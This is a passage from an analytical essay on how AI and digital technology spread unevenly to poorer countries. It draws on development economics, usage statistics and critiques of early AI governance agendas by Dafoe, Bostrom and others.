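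Suppose that computers double the effectiveness of two schools, raising one from 6 to 12 and the other from 2 to 4. The gap between them doubles from 4 to 8, but the better school is still three times as good. The ratio widens only if the better school gets a larger multiplier. Toyama gave three reasons why this tends to happen. Richer people can buy more technology, and companies design it for them. They also have the education and contacts to get more out of it. And people whose efforts have seldom been rewarded may have little motive to use a computer for study. In Toyama's example, a researcher and a poor farmer each have a day and an internet connection to raise money for charity, and the researcher would raise far more.

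Toyama drew partly on Mark Warschauer's studies, in which computers helped well-run schools but either did nothing for struggling ones or made them worse. The Peruvian results, published a year later, fit his argument well.

*The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen's study of fishing in the Indian state of Kerala, fits Toyama's theory less well. Jensen followed 300 fishing boats as mobile phone coverage spread along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001. Before they had phones, crews often landed their catch at a beach with no buyers left and threw the fish away. Once they could call ahead, the waste stopped, profits rose by about 8% and consumers paid about 4% less. The crews were not highly educated, and nobody had trained them. Toyama could answer that they already had boats, buyers and a strong motive, so the phone had plenty to amplify. That answer is reasonable, but it risks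 the same circularity as Abramovitz's social capability. The theory is more useful as advice to ask who will use the equipment, and for what, before buying it.

### Adverse digital incorporation

Research on access, skills and amplification mostly concerns people who gain too little from technology. Richard Heeks, who studies digital development at the University of Manchester, argued in 2022 that people can also lose because of the way a digital system includes them. He called this adverse digital incorporation, and defined it as a stronger group using a digital system to take a disproportionate share of the value of a weaker group's work or resources. Heeks adapted the idea from research on chronic poverty, where scholars had found that some people stayed poor even after joining the market.

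Some drivers and couriers who work through apps in South Africa earn less than the minimum wage, for example, while the platforms set the terms and can easily replace anyone who objects. In Ecuador, an American-funded project recorded how the Shuar people use hundreds of local plants as medicine, and the information ended up in a closed database for drug companies. According to Heeks, people may join such systems because they do not foresee the harm, because the state compels them, or because they have no better option, as with migrants whom other employers will not hire. Some people stay out on purpose. Residents of informal settlements have refused to let anyone map their homes because they expect the authorities to use the map to evict them.

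The word "disproportionate" requires a standard of fair shares, which Heeks did not supply. A courier may be underpaid and still earn more than before, and Heeks accepted that people often get something from these systems. But his argument weakens the case for treating connection as a benefit, because official statistics count both the underpaid courier and the fishing crew in Kerala as people who are online.

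### Internet, AI and compute in 2025 and 2026

ITU puts internet use in 2026 at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It defines an internet user as anyone who has been online in the past three months, anywhere and on any device, so someone who borrows a phone once a month counts the same as someone who is online every day. Its other figures suggest how much this definition leaves out. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, a basic data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the international target.

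Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of AI use. One report covers 2025 (Microsoft, 2026), and a later one covers the first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the second-quarter figures in *微软报告* (2026).

| Period | Global North (% of working-age people) | Global South (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
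| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft said that use grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during 2025. This is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but both grew by about 8% relative to their starting levels, and the ratio between them has hardly changed since. The gap has therefore widened mostly because the two groups grew at about the same rate from unequal starting points, as with the two schools.

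These numbers are estimates from limited data. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft takes anonymous records of activity on its own products and adjusts them for people who have other devices or use only a phone. These adjustments probably affect the estimates most in poor countries, where few people own a computer. *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) warns that coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Anyone who visits a chatbot once counts as a user, whatever they do there. Microsoft now counts users over a quarter instead of half a year, which gives people less time to make that visit, so growth in 2026 may be a little faster than it looks.

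Averages for the North and South also hide large differences within each group. 凤凰网 reported that only 33.0% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 64.3% of Singaporeans, so building the leading models does not guarantee wide use at home. In the South, the sharper divide may be between middle-income and low-income countries. Vota (2026), in *Why Does AI4D Ignore Billions of People in the Global South?*, puts the middle-income share of ChatGPT's traffic at more than 40%, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. Vota gives no source, but in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), the World Bank economists Yan Liu and He Wang found that middle-income countries accounted for more than 50% of traffic to the top 40 AI tools, and low-income countries for less than 1%. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people,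 so even half of the traffic is less than their share of the population.

Language explains part of the difference. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, AI use is lower than income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Better performance in Asian languages helped speed up adoption in Asia in early 2026. Developers regularly test only a few languages. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published scores on a multiple-choice exam translated into 14 languages. The model got about 91% of the questions right in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. Neither Chichewa nor Lao was included. An exam translated from English is also a poor guide to whether a model understands everyday speech, such as a Malawian farmer's description of a sick goat.

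Compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is far more geographically concentrated than AI use. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of 500 large systems in March 2025, and China had 15%. Their list covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total. Oxford researchers found that cloud companies rent out AI chips located in only 32 countries, *The New York Times* reported in *The Global A.I. Divide* (2025). That count excludes private and government machines. Neither figure measures who can use the chips, since a company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia. A dependency theorist would answer that the company can do so only while the owner and the American government allow it.

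### Skipping stages

Optimists reply that poor countries can skip some of the stages that rich ones went through. Most Africans who have a phone never had a landline, and a cheap AI model on that phone might likewise make up for a shortage of doctors, teachers or business advisers.

The standard example of success is M-Pesa, which the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in 2007 to let people without bank accounts send money by text message. Customers hand cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits their phone, and the recipient collects cash from another shopkeeper. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households that had gained many such shopkeepers nearby between 2008 and 2010 with households that had gained few. By 2014 the first group was spending more than the second. Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted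 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. Milford Bateman and colleagues objected in 2019 that Suri and Jack had ignored the small businesses that new competitors had driven out and the debts that people had run up through their phones.

Even if the estimate is right, Kenyans skipped only the bank branch. They still needed tens of thousands of shopkeepers with cash on hand, a phone company that most of the country already used, and a central bank willing to let that company handle money. In South Africa, where most adults had bank accounts, Vodacom hoped for ten million M-Pesa users but had about 76,000 active ones when it closed the service in 2016.

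Supporters of telecentres, which were rooms with a computer and an internet connection in poor villages, expected them to bring distance education, remote medical care and honest government services. Some in India wanted one in each of the country's 640,000 villages. There were successes, such as a farmer who saved an okra crop worth over a hundred dollars by consulting an expert over video. But Toyama found that most centres could not earn the roughly one hundred dollars a month they cost to run, and that many closed within a few years. Their customers were mainly educated young men who came to play games and watch films. The few centres that lasted usually had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Toyama conceded that most studies of telecentres were small and not very rigorous, though their findings largely agreed.

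AI models are much cheaper than telecentres and their price is falling fast, but the first experiments suggest that they too can amplify existing differences. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues describe giving a random half of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

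A trial in Nigeria had better results. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that secondary-school pupils who practised English with an AI model after school for six weeks gained 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short course. Teachers guided the pupils in school computer rooms.

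## What the first AI governance agendas said about poorer countries, 2013 to 2019

The founders of AI governance came to it from the study of war and human extinction. In 2013 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of rival teams competing to build advanced AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a much wider audience to the dangers of machines far more intelligent than humans. In 2017 Dafoe, who had previously studied why war has declined, told a conference in Boston that the world urgently needed research on "AI grand strategy".

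The field was still tiny. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said that the Oxford group had almost a dozen members, who were still working out which problems were important and which they could solve.

### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out 53 pages of questions for newcomers. It was written for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized extreme stakes, many of them from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Dafoe therefore concentrated on extreme risks, but added that this focus did not imply that they were likely or more important than other risks.

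Dafoe studied risks more than opportunities partly because he thought markets were less likely to deal with risks. That is often true, but markets also neglect opportunities whose beneficiaries cannot pay. Few companies would earn much from a model that understands Chichewa, so researchers who leave opportunities to the market overlook many of those that matter most in Malawi.

Dafoe described four possible catastrophes. Governments might use AI to make totalitarian rule permanent, or great powers might go to war without intending to. Developers might build superhuman systems that do not share human values. Competition might gradually force everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up. All four would also harm poor countries, so a focus on catastrophe does not by itself show indifference to the people who live there.

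The agenda has three clusters of questions, which Dafoe compared to the work of building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI can do and how fast it is improving, which is like a builder's knowledge of the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics covers the conflicting aims of governments, companies and the public, who resemble the city's developers, residents and businesses. Research on ideal governance covers what everyone would build if they could cooperate, which is like the city's master plan.

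Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed of the three clusters, both in the agenda and among people working in the field. This cluster included research on what different publics and cultural groups want from AI, so the part of the agenda best suited to studying what poorer countries wanted was also the least developed.

### What the agenda included about poorer countries

The agenda never uses the terms "Global South", "Africa" or "India", even in its footnotes. It uses "developing" three times, always as a verb, as in "the costs of developing the system". It mentions China about a dozen times. It mentions South Korea, a major success of technological catch-up, once, in a footnote about cultures that esteem the board game Go.

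Such counts can mislead because a writer may discuss poorer countries in other terms, as Dafoe briefly did. In Section 4.2, Dafoe predicted that AI will very likely increase inequality between people, and "probably also between countries". Digital products cost little to copy, so one firm can serve a whole market and take most of the income. AI also replaces workers, which shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, who are fewer and richer. Dafoe cited studies of voters and workers in Europe and the United States to show that automation may already be affecting politics.

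In Section 5, Dafoe applies the same reasoning to the world economy. If AI companies keep gaining from size and from clustering in places like Silicon Valley, a few could capture most of the value worldwide. He wrote that countries without AI industries already worried about "being shut out of the most rewarding part of the global value chain". Prebisch and the dependency theorists had made the same complaint about manufacturing since 1949. For further reading, footnote 97 lists a single paper on "high development theory", by the political scientist Steven Weber.

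Development economists had spent decades on several of Dafoe's other questions. Dafoe asked what electrification and industrialization could teach about AI, how countries might find a profitable niche, and how easily a newcomer could "leapfrog" the leaders. Dafoe also asked whether governments would need a global tax system to stop companies from moving to wherever taxes were lowest. But Dafoe's named examples of countries trying to keep or capture the gains were Canada, China and the members of the European Union.

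Catch-up appears again in the section on races, where Dafoe introduced questions about "retaining a lead or catching up". The three questions that follow are all about how a leader could stay ahead.

Dafoe also ranks economics below security in the agenda. Dafoe considered research on the world economy most relevant while AI had no strategic military benefit, because once it did, the logic of security would "likely dominate, or at least heavily shape" economic decisions. The agenda gives economics about two pages and international security about six. Dafoe was predicting how governments would behave, and India's experience with the Cray supercomputer suggests that the prediction was sound, since American officials had treated a computer for weather forecasting as a possible weapon. But an agenda also guides how researchers spend their time. If security is likely to crowd out development in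 government, independent researchers have some reason to work on development.

Dafoe recommended learning from specialists in international relations, national security, ethics and religion, among others, but did not mention development economists. Dafoe also advised newcomers to learn about the design of institutions from political scientists "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". The same advice would have applied to growth and inequality between countries, which development economists study.

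Dafoe recognized that AI might widen the gap between countries and that some governments feared exclusion, so the charge that he left poorer countries out is too strong. But he gave these points only a few sentences and one reference, and left out almost all of the research on technological catch-up, dependency and digital divides.

### The argument for limiting diffusion

The passage that best supports the critics is in section 6.2, on whether governments or companies might close off AI research. At the time, as Dafoe noted, researchers did most basic work in the open. If a race was likely, and a close race was more dangerous than one with a clear leader, Dafoe thought it would "arguably be preferable" for leaders to prevent their capabilities from diffusing. With the reasoning from nearby sections filled in, the argument has six steps:

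1. Developers will probably race to build advanced AI, because the first to succeed may gain great wealth or power.
2. Making a powerful system safe takes time or reduces its performance.
3. A developer with a close rival will be tempted to skip this work, because the rival might otherwise take the lead.
4. A race is therefore more dangerous when the leader has a small margin.
5. When capabilities spread, the leader's margin shrinks.
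6. Leaders should therefore try to stop their capabilities from spreading.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) had explained the third step with an example in which the safety work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is ready. A leader that is nine months ahead can do this work and still finish first. If publishing its methods has cut that lead to three months, it has to choose between doing the safety work and finishing first.

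The fourth step is the least certain. It comes from formal models of races. Dafoe asked in the next section whether it was "a robust conclusion", citing a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. The argument also assumes that leaders would spend their extra time on safety, but they might use it to get further ahead or to exploit their power over everyone else.

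The argument gives an American company a reason to keep its methods from a Chinese or American competitor, but not from a poor country such as Malawi. Suppose a country is ten years behind the leader and open publication would halve the gap. The leader would still be five years ahead, far more than the six months in Bostrom's example, so helping that country would not make the race more dangerous.

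A company that stops publishing its methods withholds them from everyone. How much a poor country loses depends on what it wants to do with AI. A hospital that only needs to use a finished model may lose little if the company still sells access at a price the hospital can afford. Engineers who want to build their own models lose much more, and their country may miss the early window of opportunity that Pérez described. Dafoe asked for the "pros and cons" of closing research, which left room for this harm, but did not name it.

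### Openness in the short and long term

Bostrom used "diffusion" as economists do. In the short term, publishing source code would speed up the spread of existing techniques, and Bostrom expected the economic benefits to outweigh the harms from weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. Free software might also reduce inequality if people had "the requisite hardware and skill to use it" and it was relevant to their needs. Bostrom mentioned these conditions only in a parenthesis, though research on digital divides had produced much the same list. Bostrom warned that open-source software tends to suit technically sophisticated users, so people with low incomes and little training might gain less than they seemed to.

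Bostrom cited Cohen and Levinthal on absorptive capacity, but only to explain why a firm might pay for research that its competitors could copy. Early AI governance researchers could therefore have applied the idea to countries and concluded that free software does little for a country that lacks the engineers to use it.

Bostrom thought that openness might make it harder in the longer term to keep advanced AI under human control, because more developers would work near the frontier and one of them would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Agreements might also be easier to reach if fewer groups had the technology. But openness would make it less likely that one small group could keep all the benefits.

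The effect on who holds power was less clear. Bostrom reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, influence would depend more on computing power, and so on existing wealth. He described computing power as "fairly widely distributed (including internationally)", which is reasonable when compared with a secret breakthrough in a single laboratory. But AI supercomputers are now concentrated in the United States, so publishing the algorithms would not have given Malawi or Laos much influence.

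Bostrom also pointed out that the verdict depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a great deal if advanced AI arrived sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding extinction, because it would prevent so many future lives. For them, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long delay in bringing AI to poor countries. Much of the disagreement between the early authors and their critics comes from this choice about whose interests count, which better evidence on technological catch-up cannot settle.

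### Dangers that could come from anywhere

Two other texts from the period gave reasons for restriction that do apply to every country. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI would make many attacks cheaper, from fraudulent emails to assassinations by drone, so more people could carry them out. They proposed research into new publication practices, such as assessing a system's risks before releasing it, or letting people use it through a controlled service without giving them the code.

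Bostrom went further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made them from simple materials, because somebody would eventually have used them. Bostrom did not claim to have proved that such a technology is possible. He discussed possible safeguards, including slowing down dangerous research, much stronger global governance and constant surveillance of everyone on Earth.

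Being far from the AI frontier does not protect a country from this danger. If a few people with a downloaded model could start a pandemic, it would not matter whether they lived in California or in a country with no AI industry. Diffusion and proliferation are the same event only for capabilities that let a few people do enormous damage, so the argument is not an objection to the AI model that helped Nigerian pupils practise English.

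The difficulty is that the same system may have both useful and dangerous capabilities. Bostrom had noted that basic AI research usually produces general techniques rather than particular applications. Dafoe similarly said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that people can often easily turn a powerful system to a task that others consider a risk. If developers can remove the dangerous capability or control access to it, they can offer the rest to everyone. Otherwise, the argument for restriction also applies to useful systems, and somebody has to weigh the benefits that poor countries would lose.

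These authors worked out the dangers of AI's spread in much more detail than the benefits, though none of them treated its spread as always dangerous. They described step by step how a race or a malicious user might cause a disaster, but gave no comparable account of how a poor country might grow richer by using AI.

### A share for everyone

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), drafted in 2016 and revised by 2018, is the most generous of the early texts towards poor countries. It discusses what governments should want if superintelligent machines were on the way. Bostrom and colleagues asked how such machines should change the priorities of people with many different views, without choosing between political philosophies.

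One of their examples is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company elsewhere builds a dangerous superintelligence, she bears part of the risk without agreeing to it, so fairness requires that she also get part of the benefit if all goes well. They extended this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, although compensation paid after a disaster could not help the people it killed.

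Bostrom and colleagues also argued that sharing would become cheap. They imagined a world economy so large that 5% of its output could give every person an income of $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, that would require total output of about $6,000 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices between countries, so it would have to double about six times, growing by a factor of 50 to 75. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that rate, with a constant population, six doublings would take about 210 years, but they cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that an economy run by human-level machines might double every year or even every month.

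They drew the same lesson for foreign aid. A rich enough country could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output, and the important thing would be that it gave something.

This paper counts against the criticism that early authors ignored the world's poor. It says that everyone has a claim to the benefits of AI, including people in countries with no AI industry. Its policy aims also include making useful products widely available quickly, which economists call diffusion.

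The paper still treats poor people mainly as recipients. The girl gets a share of what others have produced, and the paper doesn't discuss whether her country could build or adapt the technology itself. Amsden and Wade had found that South Korea and Taiwan grew rich largely because their firms learned to run and improve foreign technology. An income of $40,000 would transform life in most countries, but people who depend on a foreign government for it would have little protection if that government stopped paying.

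The record of past promises is discouraging, as Moon had found with TRIPS. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed concrete policies, and research on such promises would have shown them how much depended on doing so.

Another of their aims, "continuity", is harder to reconcile with catch-up. They warned that superintelligence might cause "permutation", in which people's future wealth depends less on how rich they are now, and argued that anyone who dislikes such reshuffling should value continuity. But countries that catch up do change places, so a government that hopes to repeat South Korea's rise past richer countries wants some permutation. In a footnote, they conceded that completely random reshuffling would on average benefit people who start out poor, but added that people who want to help the poor usually prefer reducing inequality to having a few of the poor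 swap places with the rich.

Bostrom and colleagues also wanted some actor to be able to impose intensive surveillance or strictly suppress dangerous knowledge, but only if nothing else would prevent a global catastrophe. They did not say in this passage who would decide when that condition was met, which would matter to governments that remember the dispute over the meaning of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

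### Limited scope, few people, little time

The early authors have a reasonable defence, and Dafoe gave much of it in the preface to his agenda. He warns that the agenda is not close to comprehensive and covers subjects beyond his expertise, and he invites specialists to write about neglected topics. Readers also should not expect a document on extreme risks to survey rural internet access.

This defence works for household broadband or the terms of a courier's contract, but less well for inequality between countries. Dafoe listed inequality among the risks in the agenda's first paragraph, and later named "extreme inequality" as a possible catastrophic vulnerability. Dafoe had put the subject within the limits, so they could not explain why it got so little attention.

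Avoiding catastrophe may also require the cooperation of poorer countries. Dafoe wanted an appealing plan for global governance. He discussed the IAEA's inspections as a model for checking compliance, but not the civilian nuclear technology that countries were promised in return for accepting them. Anyone designing a similar agreement for AI would need to know what poorer countries would ask for, even if preventing extinction were the only goal.

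The small size of the field is a better excuse, since a dozen people who had only just begun could not master every relevant discipline, but it does not explain which older literature they chose first. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that many in the group had read a great deal about attempts in the 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control. Those attempts were an obvious precedent for people worried about catastrophe. As a result, they knew the history of proliferation much better than the history of diffusion, and their first questions reflected this.

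The last part of the defence is that advanced AI might arrive soon. Dafoe considered questions of domestic politics, including inequality, "generally less relevant" if AI with general intelligence arrived within ten years. Someone who expects that may sensibly put off studying how countries grow over half a century. However, the AI experts in the survey Dafoe cited estimated only about a 10% chance of AI that outperforms humans at everything within ten years, and about 25% within twenty. Early arrival might deserve extra attention because it would leave less time to prepare, but by those estimates such AI was unlikely within twenty years.

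Short timelines also make some development questions more urgent. In the Nelson and Phelps model, a country falls further behind when the frontier speeds up, unless it learns faster too. If advanced AI arrives within ten years, governments and companies will decide in that time who has access to it and on what terms. Poorer countries would have little time to train engineers or negotiate, and researchers who had put off studying these questions would have nothing ready to offer them.

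### Dafoe's 2022 overview

In May 2022 Dafoe wrote a new introduction to the field, *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, as the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. It is broader than the agenda. It calls for a field open to different motives and perspectives, and defines good governance as inclusive as well as safe and effective. Dafoe had already used the word "inclusive" in a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019).

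Economic growth is more prominent in the chapter than in the 2018 agenda. Dafoe described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, which could in principle benefit every group if the winners compensated the losers, but wrote that such technologies also cause some countries to rise and others to fall. Inequality appears in the heading of the first group of risks, where the 2018 agenda listed only totalitarianism, but the discussion under that heading is about how falling wages might undermine democracy.

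Dafoe became less definite about inequality between countries. He wrote in 2018 that AI would "probably" increase it, but in 2022 that information technology pushed towards greater inequality between firms, individuals "and even possibly countries". He also saw reason for optimism because digital services are cheap to copy and often free. He suggested that the free services available on a smartphone might be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to the user, and noted that a billionaire uses much the same maps, films and social media as a person on a median wage.

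This is a fair point about people who are already well connected, but it is much weaker for people who are still offline and for smartphone owners who cannot afford data or whose language the service does not support. A free service also does not give a country the income from producing it, which the governments in the 2018 agenda worried about losing.

Dafoe still discussed great-power competition at the greatest length. He returned to the danger that rivals in a close race would neglect safety, and listed the wide diffusion of AI expertise and resources among the reasons military AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. The chapter did not discuss developing countries as a group. The handbook's editors gave that subject to other contributors, in chapter 48, *The Critical Roles of Global South Stakeholders in AI Governance*.

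## Economists apply development theory to AI, from 2017

Dafoe's 2018 agenda cited only one paper on development theory, Steven Weber's *Data, Development, and Growth* (2017). Weber drew on twentieth-century theories of development, citing Cardoso and Faletto among others, and concluded that it matters what kind of data a country exports. Economists soon asked similar questions about AI itself.

### Raw data and data products

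Weber distinguished raw data, such as records of where people travel, from the valuable products companies make from it, such as traffic forecasts. Poorer countries have plenty of raw data. *Data are a development issue*, a VoxEU column by the policy scholar Susan Aaronson, summarises Weber as arguing that these countries find the data much harder to analyse, because analysis requires expensive infrastructure and highly skilled workers. Importing the finished product is easier, and people who use it generate more data for the foreign company.

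Weber feared that countries with large stocks of data and the skill to analyse them would become a core, while the rest became a periphery that grew steadily less able to innovate. Suppose that most drivers in Lagos use a navigation app made in California. Their phones constantly send the company traffic data, which it gets for free and uses to predict delays. A Lagos bus company must buy those predictions from abroad. Better predictions attract more drivers, who supply more data. A Nigerian rival to the app that starts later has less data and fewer customers to pay for engineers.

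Such a country resembles the commodity exporters in the Prebisch–Singer thesis, but is in some ways worse off. Coffee growers earn something from their exports, and their coffee does not help the buyer design better tractors. But exporting data does not use it up, so Nigeria could in principle keep a copy and build on it. Raw data seldom has a market price, so economists cannot test Weber's argument the way they tested the Prebisch–Singer thesis.

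### Keeping data at home

Weber discussed two policies in particular. Data localization requires companies to store or process data inside the country. Import substitution would mean making data products at home, as Latin American governments had tried to do with manufactured goods.

Azmeh, Foster and Abd Rabuh (2021), in *The Rise of the Data Economy and Policy Strategies for Digital Development*, showed why localization may achieve little by itself. They divided the data economy into collection, storage, analysis and use in products, each with its own obstacles. Storage needs huge investment but creates few local jobs, mainly for technicians and guards, because analysts can do most of the work from abroad. Forcing a company to build a data centre may therefore not bring skills to the country. Azmeh and colleagues saw three other possible strategies: sharing data selectively, taking on lower-paid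 data processing, or building applications for a particular industry.

Large economies such as India, Indonesia and South Africa have leaned towards controlling data, while Estonia and Costa Rica have welcomed foreign digital companies. Both approaches are probably sensible, since a company that would accept India's conditions to reach Indian customers might leave Costa Rica if it imposed the same ones.

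The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects localization altogether. In a paper on data nationalism, ITIF (2019) called the focus on where companies store data mistaken and costly, and recommended cheaper technology and better training in data science. Aaronson's comparison of 42 developing countries gives this view some support. Mexico scored highest on her measures of skills, regulation and public data, although it had signed a trade agreement with binding rules on the free flow of data. But one country's scores cannot show whether those rules helped Mexico, and the measures do not cover how much income it keeps from its data.

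Trade agreements can prevent governments from trying localization at all. UNCTAD, which had prepared the text of the failed code on technology transfer, argued that developing countries should preserve and perhaps expand their freedom to set digital policy. The dispute continues, and *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) warns that limits in trade agreements could undercut the regulation of data. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, published the paper.

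### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, were more worried about exports of goods. Their 2021 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argued that AI could reverse some of the gains poorer countries had made from trade over the previous fifty years. Many of these countries export natural resources or goods made with cheap labour, and AI may reduce the need for both the resources and the labour.

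An example shows how a low-wage country can lose its advantage. Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew and needs $4 of cloth. Workers earn $20 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, and shipping a shirt from the poor country costs $1. A new machine then cuts the work to three minutes and costs $1.50 per shirt.

| Cost per shirt | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4 + $20 = $24.00 | $4 + $2 + $1 shipping = $7.00 |
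| By machine | $4 + $1 + $1.50 = $6.50 | $4 + $0.10 + $1.50 + $1 shipping = $6.60 |

Wages in the rich country are still ten times as high, but cheap labour now saves only 90 cents a shirt, down from $18, and shipping costs more than that. Hand sewing in the poor country can match the new price only if wages there fall from $2.00 to $1.50 an hour. These figures are invented, and sewing has been difficult to automate, but the same arithmetic applies to any product in which labour is the main cost.

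Korinek and Stiglitz put the argument into a model of the whole world economy. Rich countries combine capital *K* with labour *L* to produce output *Y*, and a poor country supplies nothing but labour, in the form of simple goods:

*Y* = *K*ᵃ *L*¹⁻ᵃ

Capital earns a share *a* of the world's income and workers earn the rest. Automation raises *a*. This increases total output, which pushes wages up, but it also gives workers a smaller share of that output, which pushes wages down.

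Suppose there are three units of capital per worker and *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output per worker rises by 12%, from 1.55 to 1.73. The workers' share drops from 60% to 50%, so the average wage falls by 7%, from 0.93 to 0.87. A country that owns no capital loses the full 7%, and any country that owns less than about 27% of the world's average capital per worker also becomes poorer. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change would raise output by 26% and wages by 5%. The model proves that automation can make a country poorer, but its units are arbitrary, so it can't be used to estimate how close the real world is to that outcome.

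The same mathematics applies to natural resources. If AI helps factories and lorries use less fuel, the climate benefits, but an oil exporter may earn less and have trouble paying for imported food. Korinek and Stiglitz warned that such a country would still face all the usual problems of development, but without the oil income.

These are short-run results. When capital becomes more productive, its owners invest more, which tends to push wages back up. If the model includes only capital and labour and the long-run interest rate is stable, workers always end up better off. They can lose permanently if something else is scarce, such as land or minerals, because its owners may collect the gains. Unskilled workers can also lose permanently to skilled ones. The pessimistic forecast therefore depends on what the economy needs besides machines and unskilled workers, and on how long people in a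 poor country have to wait for new investment.

Simple manufacturing had also been the first step for South Korea and most of East Asia. Korinek and Stiglitz recalled that foreign advisers told South Korea to specialize in rice, where it then had an advantage, but it chose industry because nobody had become rich by growing rice. Pérez had thought that mature industries were useful mainly for teaching basic skills. If machines take over that work, countries that industrialize later will lose both the wages and the training.

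### Superstar countries and who compensates the losers

Korinek and Stiglitz, like Dafoe, expected a few AI companies to serve the whole world and take most of the income. They added that the data these companies collect from customers would help keep rivals out, and that the result could be "superstar countries" that keep most of the profits. They also expected poor countries to find it harder to catch up, because private companies hold much of the knowledge behind AI, whereas governments had paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and let anyone use it. They found no evidence that selling data would earn poor countries enough to make up for their losses.

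Their advice to poorer countries starts with taxing land and monopoly profits, since such taxes do little to discourage useful work. Digital platforms could help collect tax from workers whose earnings have always been hard to trace, such as taxi drivers, because a ride-hailing app records every fare and most tips. Governments could spend the money on road building, teaching and elder care, which employ many people. They could also encourage firms to adopt technologies that need more workers, and use AI to advise farmers on local soil and weather.

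Korinek and Stiglitz also hoped that service exports, such as call centres and tourism, could replace some goods exports. They admitted that the services easiest to move abroad may also be the easiest to automate. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because AI models that can hold a conversation threaten call centres more directly than they threaten garment factories.

The international remedies are more ambitious:

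- Governments would divide a multinational's profits between countries by a formula and tax them at a global minimum rate. The formula would have to include more than sales, which could put poorer countries at a disadvantage.
- Developing countries would set up a joint competition authority, because some technology companies are worth more than a whole country's annual output.
- Poor countries could use inventions freely before the patents expire in rich ones. This would cost inventors little, since they make most of their money in rich countries, but it would not help where companies keep their algorithms secret.

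A government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers within its own country, but no institution can do this when the winners live in California and the losers in Dhaka. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that rich countries would have the political will to compensate losers abroad. Their best hope was that rich countries would act to avoid a backlash against globalization. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had been more hopeful about sharing the gains, but the record of the TRIPS agreement supports Korinek and Stiglitz's doubts.

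The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's group in Oxford, lists the paper on its website, so it would be unfair to say that the field ignored development economics altogether. The listing is a weaker defence of the early agendas, which came out before the paper, and one paper does not show that the centre changed its priorities.

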